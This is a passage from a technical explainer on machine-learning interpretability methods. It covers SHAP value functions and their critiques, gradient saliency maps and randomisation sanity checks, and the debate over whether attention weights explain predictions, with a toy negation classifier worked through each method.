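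In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that both versions are useful, but for different purposes. They trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default, then reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with the one with the highest SHAP value. The predicted risk fell much further when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the other. This was close to inevitable, because for a linear model, the interventional value of a feature is exactly how much the score changes when that feature is reset to its average.

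In their second experiment, on discovering relevant genes, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. However, interventional values worked about as well with a different kind of linear model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours.

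The distinction is still in use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions and compares them on prediction tasks from US census data. The interventional and baseline versions are better for faithfulness, in the sense of what the model used, because they never credit an unused feature. The conditional version can still help an auditor. Chen and colleagues note that it can show when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out, although a simple check of correlations can show this too.

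Some of the objections from Kumar and colleagues apply to every value function. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with an average of zero. If their values are 100 and 0.01, the output is 1 and each feature gets a SHAP value of 0.5, just as it would if both values were 1. The equal split is defensible because resetting either feature to zero removes the whole output, but it doesn't show how the output responds to smaller changes. SHAP values can also mislead people who use them to decide what to change. If the score is 2 − (x − 1)² and x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, a person at x = 1 gets a SHAP value of +2. That person might try to raise x further, which would lower the score because it is already at its maximum.

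### Large values for "irrelevant" features

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise a more basic objection, which applies even to exactly computed Shapley values. They define a feature's relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are, and minimal if dropping any member removes that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. For the Shapley values, their value function is the average output over all inputs that share the known feature values, with every input equally likely.

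The toy model has the same problem. The text "not film" has a score of 0. The absence of "good" guarantees that score by itself, so "not" is irrelevant in this sense. But if all eight texts are equally likely, the SHAP value of "not" is −0.5 and that of the absence of "good" is +0.5, so the irrelevant feature gets a value as large in magnitude as the only relevant one.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can get non-zero values, that relevant ones can get zero, and that both can happen in the same explanation. In one case in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), the feature with the largest value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs failures for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports misleading values for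 publicly available classifiers such as decision trees. The last paper leaves baseline versions to future work, but the toy example suggests that they can have the same problem. With the empty-text baseline, "good" gets 0 in "not good film", although the score of −2 requires it.

How damaging this is depends on what a user takes a SHAP value to mean. The toy classifier does read "not", even though the word is called irrelevant here, and "not" would matter if "good" were present. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 thesis that predates the counterexamples, describes Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid kinds of ground truth. Shapley values average a feature's effect over a neighbourhood of the input, while a minimal sufficient set concerns the input in isolation. On this view, the counterexamples show that the two can't be used interchangeably. But they are a serious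 problem for anyone who takes a large SHAP value to mean that the feature helped to settle the decision, as a patient or a defendant naturally might.

One could also keep Shapley's formula but change the value function, so that a set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. For "not film", the absence of "good" then gets 1 and "not" gets 0. For "not good film", "not" and "good" get 0.5 each. The irrelevant features now get 0, but the values no longer show whether a word raised or lowered the score, or by how much.

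SHAP's critics have started to propose repairs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) rejects existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but offers a new definition based on Shapley values that it claims overcomes all the reported limitations. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) describes other responses to the counterexamples, including power indices from the study of voting. But Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still treat ordinary SHAP's use of Shapley values as a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

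### Transformers do not add up their words

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are particularly poorly described as sums of separate word contributions. Readers can easily take a list of SHAP values to describe such a sum, in which removing a word with a value of 0.3 should lower the output by 0.3.

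The proof uses a text that repeats one word. An attention layer in a transformer computes a weighted average of vectors that represent the words, with weights that add up to 1. If all the words are the same, so are the vectors, and their average is the same vector however many there are. The output for "perfect" is therefore the same as the output for "perfect perfect perfect". In an additive model, every extra "perfect" would raise the score by the same amount. The argument also holds for several layers, so such a transformer cannot represent any additive model except constant ones and those that depend only on the first word.

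The theorem leaves out positional embeddings, which real transformers use to encode each word's position. With them, a network could in principle count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size can't do this for all texts. To test the claim, they trained standard transformers with positional embeddings, including BERT and GPT-2, on artificial texts whose true score was a sum of word weights. When they repeated "perfect", the transformers' output stayed almost constant, while simpler fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well.

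The true weight of "perfect" was 1.5, but its SHAP values for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. The values did not recover the rule behind the data, largely because the transformers had not learned it. When a nearly constant output is divided among more copies of the word, each copy's share shrinks. But the SHAP values are also a poor guide to the transformer itself. With ten copies, they imply that deleting one would remove about a tenth of the effect, when it would hardly change the output.

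Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate called SLALOM that gives each word two numbers, a value u and an importance s. The predicted score, expressed as log odds, is

F = Σ αᵢ u(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σ exp(s(tⱼ))

where tᵢ is the i-th word. The value is the score the word would have alone, and the importance determines its weight in the average when other words are present. In one film review, for instance, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

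The researchers removed up to ten words from real reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output. The more accurate of two SLALOM variants had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. It took 3.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP with the same number of samples. It was level with SHAP on a test that used only the ranking of the words, so its advantage lies in predicting the size of an effect. It was also less reliable on Mamba, a language model that does not use attention.

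SLALOM cannot represent the toy classifier either. A weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest values it averages. The single-word texts fix the value of "not" at 0 and that of "good" at 2, so SLALOM must give "not good" a score between 0 and 2, but the classifier gives it −2. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning of phrases, which matters for negation.

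### Scoring groups of words

An explanation can capture negation if it gives numbers to groups of words as well as to single words. But a text of 256 words has about 10⁷⁷ possible groups. *SPEX* (2025) applies a sparse Fourier transform to this problem in large language models. If only a small fraction of the groups have a noticeable effect, the algorithm can find them without trying every group.

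The transform is easy to carry out on the toy classifier. Let a be +1 when "not" is absent and −1 when it is present, and define b in the same way for "good". The score then becomes

f = a − ab

Only two of the eight possible terms remain, one for "not" and one for the pair "not" and "good", and their sum reproduces the score of every text in the table. These terms also explain why the empty-text SHAP value of "good" is 0. Between the empty text and the full one, a changes from +1 to −1, and SHAP assigns the whole change of −2 to "not". The product ab is +1 in both texts, so it contributes no change to divide between the two words. "Good" affects the score only through this product, and a SHAP explanation cannot show that.

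The original formula, 2g − 4ng, also lists interactions, with 2 for "good" and −4 for the pair. *SPEX* uses the Fourier form because it is less sensitive to noise. In the original form, calculating the coefficient for a group of ten words means adding and subtracting 1,024 model outputs, and small errors in them can accumulate. These errors stay small in the Fourier coefficients, which can still be used to calculate Shapley values and other common scores.

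A follow-up method, *ProxySPEX* (2025), is designed to need fewer runs of the language model. In its experiments on sentiment classification with 256 to 512 input features, and on image captioning with 60 to 85, about 200 coefficients were often enough to match the faithfulness of a much larger set. That is a tiny fraction of all possible groups of features, but a list of 200 terms, many of them for combinations of words, is still hard for a person to take in. The coefficients also describe how the model responds when parts of the input are hidden, so they depend on how the researchers chose to hide them.

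## What do gradient saliency maps show?

Unlike LIME and KernelSHAP, gradient methods use the network's own weights. They need one backward pass or a modest number of them, and they give every pixel its own value without first dividing the image into patches.

The simplest saliency map shows the plain gradient, ∂S/∂xᵢ for each input number xᵢ, where S is the score of the class in question. To compute it for "not good film", one has to treat the toy score f = 2g − 4ng as a smooth function, in which n, g and m can take any value between 0 and 1. The slopes are

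∂f/∂n = −4g, ∂f/∂g = 2 − 4n, ∂f/∂m = 0

and at the full text they equal −4, −2 and 0. These are also the leave-one-out values, because the score changes at a constant rate as any single word fades out. They add up to −6 although the score is −2, since the term −4ng counts in full against both words.

Gradients assume a smooth function, but a word is either in a text or not, so the table of eight texts doesn't determine the score at n = 0.5. The formula 2g − 4n²g gives all eight texts the same scores as before, but its slope for "not" at the full text is −8 instead of −4. Networks that read text have a similar problem, because they turn each word into a list of numbers, and a small change to those numbers usually doesn't correspond to any word.

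Saturation is another problem for plain gradients. Suppose a pixel's brightness x runs from 0 to 1 and the pixel contributes min(1, 2x) to the score. At full brightness the slope is 0, so the map leaves the pixel blank, even though turning it black would lower the score by 1. Multiplying each slope by the input value can address saturation and make the map less diffuse, according to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It cannot help this pixel, because the slope is 0 and so the product is also 0. It also changes nothing in the toy example, where all three words have the value 1.

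### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes along the way from a baseline x̄ to the input x, instead of only at the end:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

The saturated pixel has a slope of 2 over the first half of the path from black and 0 over the second half. Its average slope is 1, which equals the pixel's contribution.

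For "not good film", all three words increase together from the empty text (α = 0) to the full text (α = 1), so n = g = m = α. The slope for "not" is −4α, which averages −2. The slope for "good" is 2 − 4α, which falls from 2 to −2 and averages 0. "Film" gets 0. The values add up to −2, which is the score of the full text minus that of the empty text. This property, called completeness, holds for any smooth model and any baseline.

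The gradient assigns −4 to "not" and −2 to "good", while Integrated Gradients assigns them −2 and 0. Both pairs are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how the score would respond to a slight reduction in one word's presence, with the rest of the text unchanged. Integrated Gradients takes the difference between the score for the full text and the score for no text, and divides it among the words. An editor deciding which word to delete needs −4 and −2, but it would be a mistake to add them together.

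The Integrated Gradients values of −2 for "not" and 0 for "good" match the SHAP values with the same baseline only because the toy formula is linear in each word. If the formula were 2g − 4n²g, the SHAP values would stay the same, because SHAP uses only the eight texts in which each word is either fully present or absent. The Integrated Gradients values would change to about −2.67 for "not" and +0.67 for "good", because the method also uses gradients at points where the words are only partly present.

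The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is "good film" instead of the empty text, "not" gets −4 and the other words get 0, which reasonably explains why this review scored lower than one without "not". For images, a common baseline is black. The factor (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) is then zero for every black pixel, so these pixels get a value of zero even if the network relies heavily on their being black.

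### Cures for noise

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look like scattered dots. The score's slope can change sharply between nearby inputs even where the score itself barely changes. For example, x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope swings between −9 and 11. Many image networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. These units put sharp bends in the score, which can make its slope differ greatly between neighbouring inputs.

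SmoothGrad averages the maps of N copies of the input, each with random noise εᵢ added:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E(x + εᵢ)

In the sine example, the average is close to 1 if the noise is much wider than the ripples. In the toy model, the values stay at −4, −2 and 0 because the slopes vary linearly and the noise cancels out.

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures by replacing negative gradients with zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM avoids pixel-level noise by working with whole activation maps, which makes its heatmaps smooth but coarse. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

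Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score itself backwards instead of a slope. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it, until the whole score has reached the pixels or words. There are several rules for the division. To try them on the toy classifier, rewrite it as a small network with one ReLU:

f = 2g − 4 ReLU(n + g − 1)

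It gives all eight texts the same scores as before. For the full text, the ReLU outputs 1 and receives a relevance of −4. Its inputs contributed 1 from "not", 1 from "good" and −1 from the constant. Under the basic rule, "not" and "good" each receive −4 and the constant receives +4. "Good" also contributes +2 directly, so the totals are −4 for "not" and −2 for "good". If the ReLU instead divides its relevance only among the positive contributions, each word receives −2, and the totals become −2 for "not" and 0 for "good".

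| Method | "not" | "good" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| LRP, basic rule | −4 | −2 | 0 | −6 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients from the empty text | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients from "good film" | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Some rows agree because many of these methods are closely related despite their different names. Sarpong and Commey list several known equivalences. For example, one standard version of LRP reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without constants, and one version of DeepLIFT approaches Integrated Gradients when the steps are small. Related methods can therefore have the same faults.

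### Scrambling the network

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model. They proposed testing saliency maps by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and, separately, by retraining the network on shuffled labels. If the map stays the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned.

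They ran the weight test on Inception v3, trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). Starting at the output, they randomised one block of layers after another until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for Inception. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not, however many layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation also gave virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate bone age and for one with completely random weights.

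Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, and the maps still correlated with the originals when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, and a picture multiplied by random numbers still shows the picture, especially if its background is all zeros.

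In the label test, the networks had to memorise shuffled labels, and they reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, and Integrated Gradients again changed its signs but kept the digit's shape. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a good explanation of a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

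Adebayo and colleagues used a network with a single small filter to explain why gradient saliency maps resemble the output of an edge detector. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLUs around it are active. The gradient is constant across a uniform area, where the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, but changes at an edge, where a different set is active. Edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter is random.

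### What the tests can and cannot decide

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of task was partly responsible for the results that made guided backpropagation look useless. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one may well do so too. Similar maps from the two networks therefore don't show that the method ignores the weights.

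They designed tasks in which the trained network should rely on different parts of the image from those highlighted in a random network's map. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both were 99% accurate. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In their examples, the maps from guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and clearly differed from those of a random network. Plain gradients did equally well. The evidence is example images rather than measured averages, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what the network has learned.

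However, if a broken network would produce the same saliency map for an ordinary photograph, such as one of a single centred bird, the map can't help a user find out whether their network works.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised how researchers measure change in saliency maps. SSIM, a common measure of similarity between two maps, depends partly on how the maps' pixels vary together. Two maps of random noise are almost uncorrelated, so SSIM rates them as almost completely different, and a method that outputs only noise passes with a near-perfect score. This favours plain gradients, which resemble noise in ReLU networks. The measure also affected the original study, where Grad-CAM's SSIM scores on Inception v3 were close to those of the two methods that failed, even though Adebayo and colleagues counted Grad-CAM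 as passing.

Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, the layers above cannot use it, so the patch should stay blank on the map whatever the upper weights are. Strong signals from below also tend to remain strong. If the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has only a few per cent chance of contributing more to a randomised neuron, according to their theorem. Some networks, such as ResNets, also have skip connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have misrepresented the model.

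They concluded that methods can only pass or fail the test, and that it should not be used to rank those that pass. Ranking methods by this test would also contradict other evidence. When they blurred the regions each map rated highest, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP identified the influential regions better than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One version averages the maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which removed some of the apparent advantage of the gradient methods. Another drops the comparison between maps altogether. It randomises the whole network and measures the relative rise in the map's entropy ξ, a measure of how evenly spread its values are:

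(ξ(after) − ξ(before)) / ξ(before)

By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. But a purely random map, which should always come last, sometimes scored slightly better than LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad on the repaired test. Hedström and colleagues also measured how consistently each version of the test responded to minor and to disruptive changes. The original and both repaired versions scored between about 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect.

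The maps from all the methods they examined changed at least somewhat when the network's weights were randomised. The claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) repeats, is therefore too strong. None of the critics dispute the principle behind the test, which is that a map that looks the same for a trained network and a randomised one is no evidence about the trained one. A user can apply this test to a particular network and image. Passing it proves very little about faithfulness, since random noise also passes, and the published rankings depend too much on the task and the similarity measure to settle which method is more faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, nevertheless lists weight randomisation as a measure of fidelity.

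### The same predictions with different gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) raised a problem that affects even an exact, noise-free gradient. A classifier with several classes turns its raw scores s into probabilities by the softmax formula:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Adding the same function h(x) to every class score doesn't change the probabilities for any input, because the factor exp(h(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the softmax. But the gradient of each score changes from ∇s_c to ∇s_c + ∇h, and h can be any smooth function.

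Suppose the toy classifier has a "positive" score equal to f and a "negative" score fixed at 0. Adding 10m to both does not change any label or its confidence, but the gradient of the positive score now gives "film" 10, "not" −4 and "good" −2. It ranks "film" highest even though that word cannot affect the decision. Integrated Gradients also gives "film" 10, as does SHAP if it explains the raw score.

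Standard training does little to prevent this, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions but have completely different saliency maps. Each map is accurate about the raw score it was computed from, which does rise with "film". But people use a map to learn why the network chose one class over another, and the raw score of a single class can't tell them that.

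Explaining the difference between two class scores, or the logarithm of the probability, helps because h cancels in both. The toy score f is such a difference, so h does not affect its −4, −2 and 0. Adebayo and colleagues, like many others, defined their maps on the raw score of one class. Without a check, researchers can't tell whether part of such a map comes from a function that all the classes share.

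### Are smoother maps less faithful?

Methods such as SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM give people a map they can read, but it's no longer the gradient of the network. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tried to measure both sides of this exchange in the same unit. They break a saliency map down into spatial frequencies, where high frequencies are fine grain and low ones are broad shapes. The expected frequency is

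EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

where S(ω) is the share of the map's power at frequency ω. A low EF means a smooth map. For faithfulness they use the explanation gap, the absolute difference between a map's EF and that of the plain gradient. The table gives the gaps, multiplied by 10,000 and averaged over 1,000 images.

| Method | Small network with ReLUs | Same design, smoothed | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
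|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| LRP | 0.005 | undefined | 0.019 | undefined |

Grad-CAM has the largest gap on three of the four networks, and SmoothGrad has the largest on the small ReLU network. The plain gradient scores 0 because the measure defines it as the standard. The measure also ignores where the map's highlights are, so a map flipped from left to right keeps the same EF and has no gap, even if it now highlights the wrong half of the picture. Guided backpropagation's zeros on the smoothed network and the vision transformer are probably trivial too, because those networks use other functions in place of ReLUs,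 which leaves the method nothing to alter. A gap therefore suggests that a method has changed the texture of the gradient, but a small gap is no reason to trust the map.

Researchers also disagree about what the grain means. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that it reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail, and support this with a theorem linking sharp changes in the network's function to high frequencies in its gradient. Binder and colleagues regard gradient noise in deep networks as largely decoupled from the prediction. The function with the sine ripples shows how both can be right. Its steep slopes are real, and the explanation gap would penalise SmoothGrad for averaging them away, but the average slope is a better guide to what happens when x falls from 1 to 0.

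The more useful result concerns the network rather than the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced each ReLU with Softplus, a rounded version whose parameter β sets how sharp the bend is:

Softplus(x; β) = (1/β) ln(1 + exp(βx))

Across four image datasets, with ten training runs each, the EF of the plain gradient generally rose as the bend became sharper. In the small network, rounding the bends with β = 0.9 reduced the EF from 0.390 to 0.202, while no post-hoc method applied to the ReLU version brought it below 0.286. The smooth map is the network's own gradient, computed without averaging or an altered backward pass. However, it describes the newly trained network, so it cannot explain decisions that an existing ReLU network has already made.

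## Do attention weights explain a prediction?

LIME, SHAP and gradient maps all require extra calculation on a trained network. A network with an attention layer already computes a weight for each word as it makes its prediction, and many researchers have presented these weights as explanations, usually as a heatmap over the text. Three papers from 2019 tested whether the weights explain the predictions. The experiments used recurrent text classifiers, which transformers have since replaced for most purposes, but the later debate still starts from these results.

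### The attention mechanism

A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, at each step. Most classifiers in this debate used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once in each direction and joins the two states for each word. This LSTM is called the encoder, and the joined state for word i is written hᵢ. Because the LSTM reads in both directions, hᵢ can contain information about any word in the text.

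The attention layer condenses these hidden states into a single one. It computes a score eᵢ for each position, turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula, and takes the weighted average:

eᵢ = v · tanh(W hᵢ + b)

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

h̄ = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

The network learns W, b and v during training, along with its other parameters. Its last layer computes the class scores from h̄ alone. When the task involves two texts, such as a question and a passage, eᵢ also depends on the second text.

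Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so a weight of 0.7 on a word means that the hidden state at that word's position accounts for 70% of what the last layer receives. The word's own share can differ, because the hidden state also draws on other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, give the example of a state at the position of "movie" that comes 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found many papers that treated attention as a way to see how a model works.

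An attention classifier can reproduce the scores of the toy model only if its encoder combines "not" and "good" before the averaging. As with SLALOM, no average of the two words' separate scores reaches −2. Take the extreme case of an encoder that stores the score of the whole text in every hidden state. For "not good film", all three states then contain −2. If the attention layer computes scores eᵢ of 0, 0.7 and 1.95, the weights are about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the output is

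0.1 × (−2) + 0.2 × (−2) + 0.7 × (−2) = −2

The heatmap would highlight "film", which doesn't affect the score of any text. Any other weights that add up to 1 would also give −2. A real LSTM is unlikely to mix its words this completely, but partial mixing causes a milder version of the same problem.

Attention weights also have no sign. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) describes a review that calls a film great and adds that it is too bad there is no home video. The words "great", "too" and "bad" got the highest weights, although "great" is positive and "too bad" is negative.

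### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace expected that faithful attention weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both expectations on several kinds of text, including film reviews, news articles, hospital records and question-answering passages.

For the first property, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by the size of the gradient, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. τ is the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the toy example, the leave-one-out effects are 4, 2 and 0 in size while the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so τ is −1.

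On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 for the LSTM and about 0.65 for a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, so that a hidden state contains nothing about the neighbouring words. Both models used the same kind of attention layer, which suggests that the LSTM's lower τ comes from the way it mixes information from different words. Jain and Wallace offer the same explanation.

Kendall's τ has a weakness here, because most words in a review hardly matter and their arbitrary ranking lowers the correlation. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but replied that gradients and leave-one-out effects, which the same noise should have affected, agreed with each other considerably better on all but one dataset. Attention and gradients may still agree on the few most important words. Agreement between methods is also a doubtful test of faithfulness, and Jain and Wallace did not claim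 that gradients were the ground truth.

For the second property, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when a single word had a large share of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. Their measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights that fall on completely different words. For many texts, the search found alternatives close to that maximum.

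For one negative review, the original attention heatmap highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The network produced the same output with hardly any attention weight on the position of "waste", even though someone who saw only the first heatmap would naturally conclude that this word made the network classify the review as negative.

Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output, probably because a few words in such a record are nearly conclusive evidence. Attention weights can therefore matter a lot for one class and very little for the other in the same classifier.

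### Removing the most attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights identify the most important hidden states, and did not examine how those states relate to words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and ran the last layer again. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some models averaged over all the words at once, while others averaged the words within each sentence and then the sentences. For the latter, the test covered only the averaging over sentences.

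Removing the most attended item nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the most attended item's weight was 0.4 higher. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted class in roughly 84 to 90% of cases, although these models typically averaged over ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy probably explains part of this. If several sentences of a question mention sport, any one of them may be enough to classify it, so removing an important sentence may not change the result.

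Serrano and Smith allowed for redundancy by removing items cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared attention with a ranking by gradient, the slope of the top class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention in more than half the test cases. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

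This comparison favors the gradient, because the gradient with respect to an attention weight directly estimates how the output changes when that weight shrinks. But people who read attention heatmaps expect the weights to predict this too. Under either ranking, word-level models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until a large fraction of the hidden states had been removed, and an explanation hundreds of words long is of little use.

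The encoder again made a large difference. The decision changed much sooner in word-level models whose encoder used only a word's two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in models with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention generally did at least as well as the gradient. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states. This fits the higher correlations that Jain and Wallace found when words were processed separately.

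### Would a trained network attend that way?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights, which Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and so 179 weights. With two classes, these have to satisfy only two equations, one to make them add up to 1 and one to keep the score the same. Countless sets of positive weights do so. The search does not require that any values of W, b and v could produce the weights it finds for one review, let alone suitable weights for thousands of reviews at once.

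They therefore trained whole rival networks. Given a base network b, the rival a minimises

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term measures how far apart the two networks' predicted probabilities are, and the second measures how far apart their attention weights are. A larger λ puts more emphasis on making the attention weights differ. On IMDb, one rival had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the base network. (F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and 1 is perfect.) Their predicted probabilities differed by 0.022 on average, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their attention weights averaged 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. On the diabetes records, comparable differences in attention reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690.

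Rival networks exist for some tasks, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that searching one text at a time had considerably exaggerated how freely attention can vary. A rival shows that good predictions don't determine where a network attends. It can't show that the base network's weights are unfaithful, because it is a different network and may really use different words. Jain and Wallace tested more directly whether a particular prediction depended on a particular weighting, by keeping a single network's hidden states fixed and changing only its attention weights.

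Attention weights also vary somewhat under ordinary training. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly similar on single sentences from film reviews, but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes. This makes the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for such records less remarkable, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to use the weights to explain negative diagnoses.

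### Does the classifier need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained networks with the attention weights fixed at equal values. If this doesn't lower performance, they argued, the task is a poor test of attention, because shuffling weights the network doesn't need will change little. The table shows their F1 scores beside the correlations from Jain and Wallace, with a range where the averages for the two classes differ.

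| Dataset | τ with gradients, LSTM | τ with gradients, words processed separately | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST (single sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.775 | 0.706 |
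| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.938 | 0.899 |

They dropped AG News and 20 Newsgroups from their later tests. This removes the lowest correlations in the table, but the rest are still only around 0.4, so the choice of easy tasks doesn't explain the general pattern.

A network can also depend on its learned attention weights even if it could have been trained to do nearly as well without them. Vashishth and colleagues found that training with equal weights from the start lowered accuracy on IMDb by only 0.8 percentage points. Imposing equal weights on a network that had already learned its own lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, because that network had come to depend on unequal weights and had no chance to adapt. A good score from a network trained with equal weights therefore doesn't prove that a network with learned weights isn't using them.

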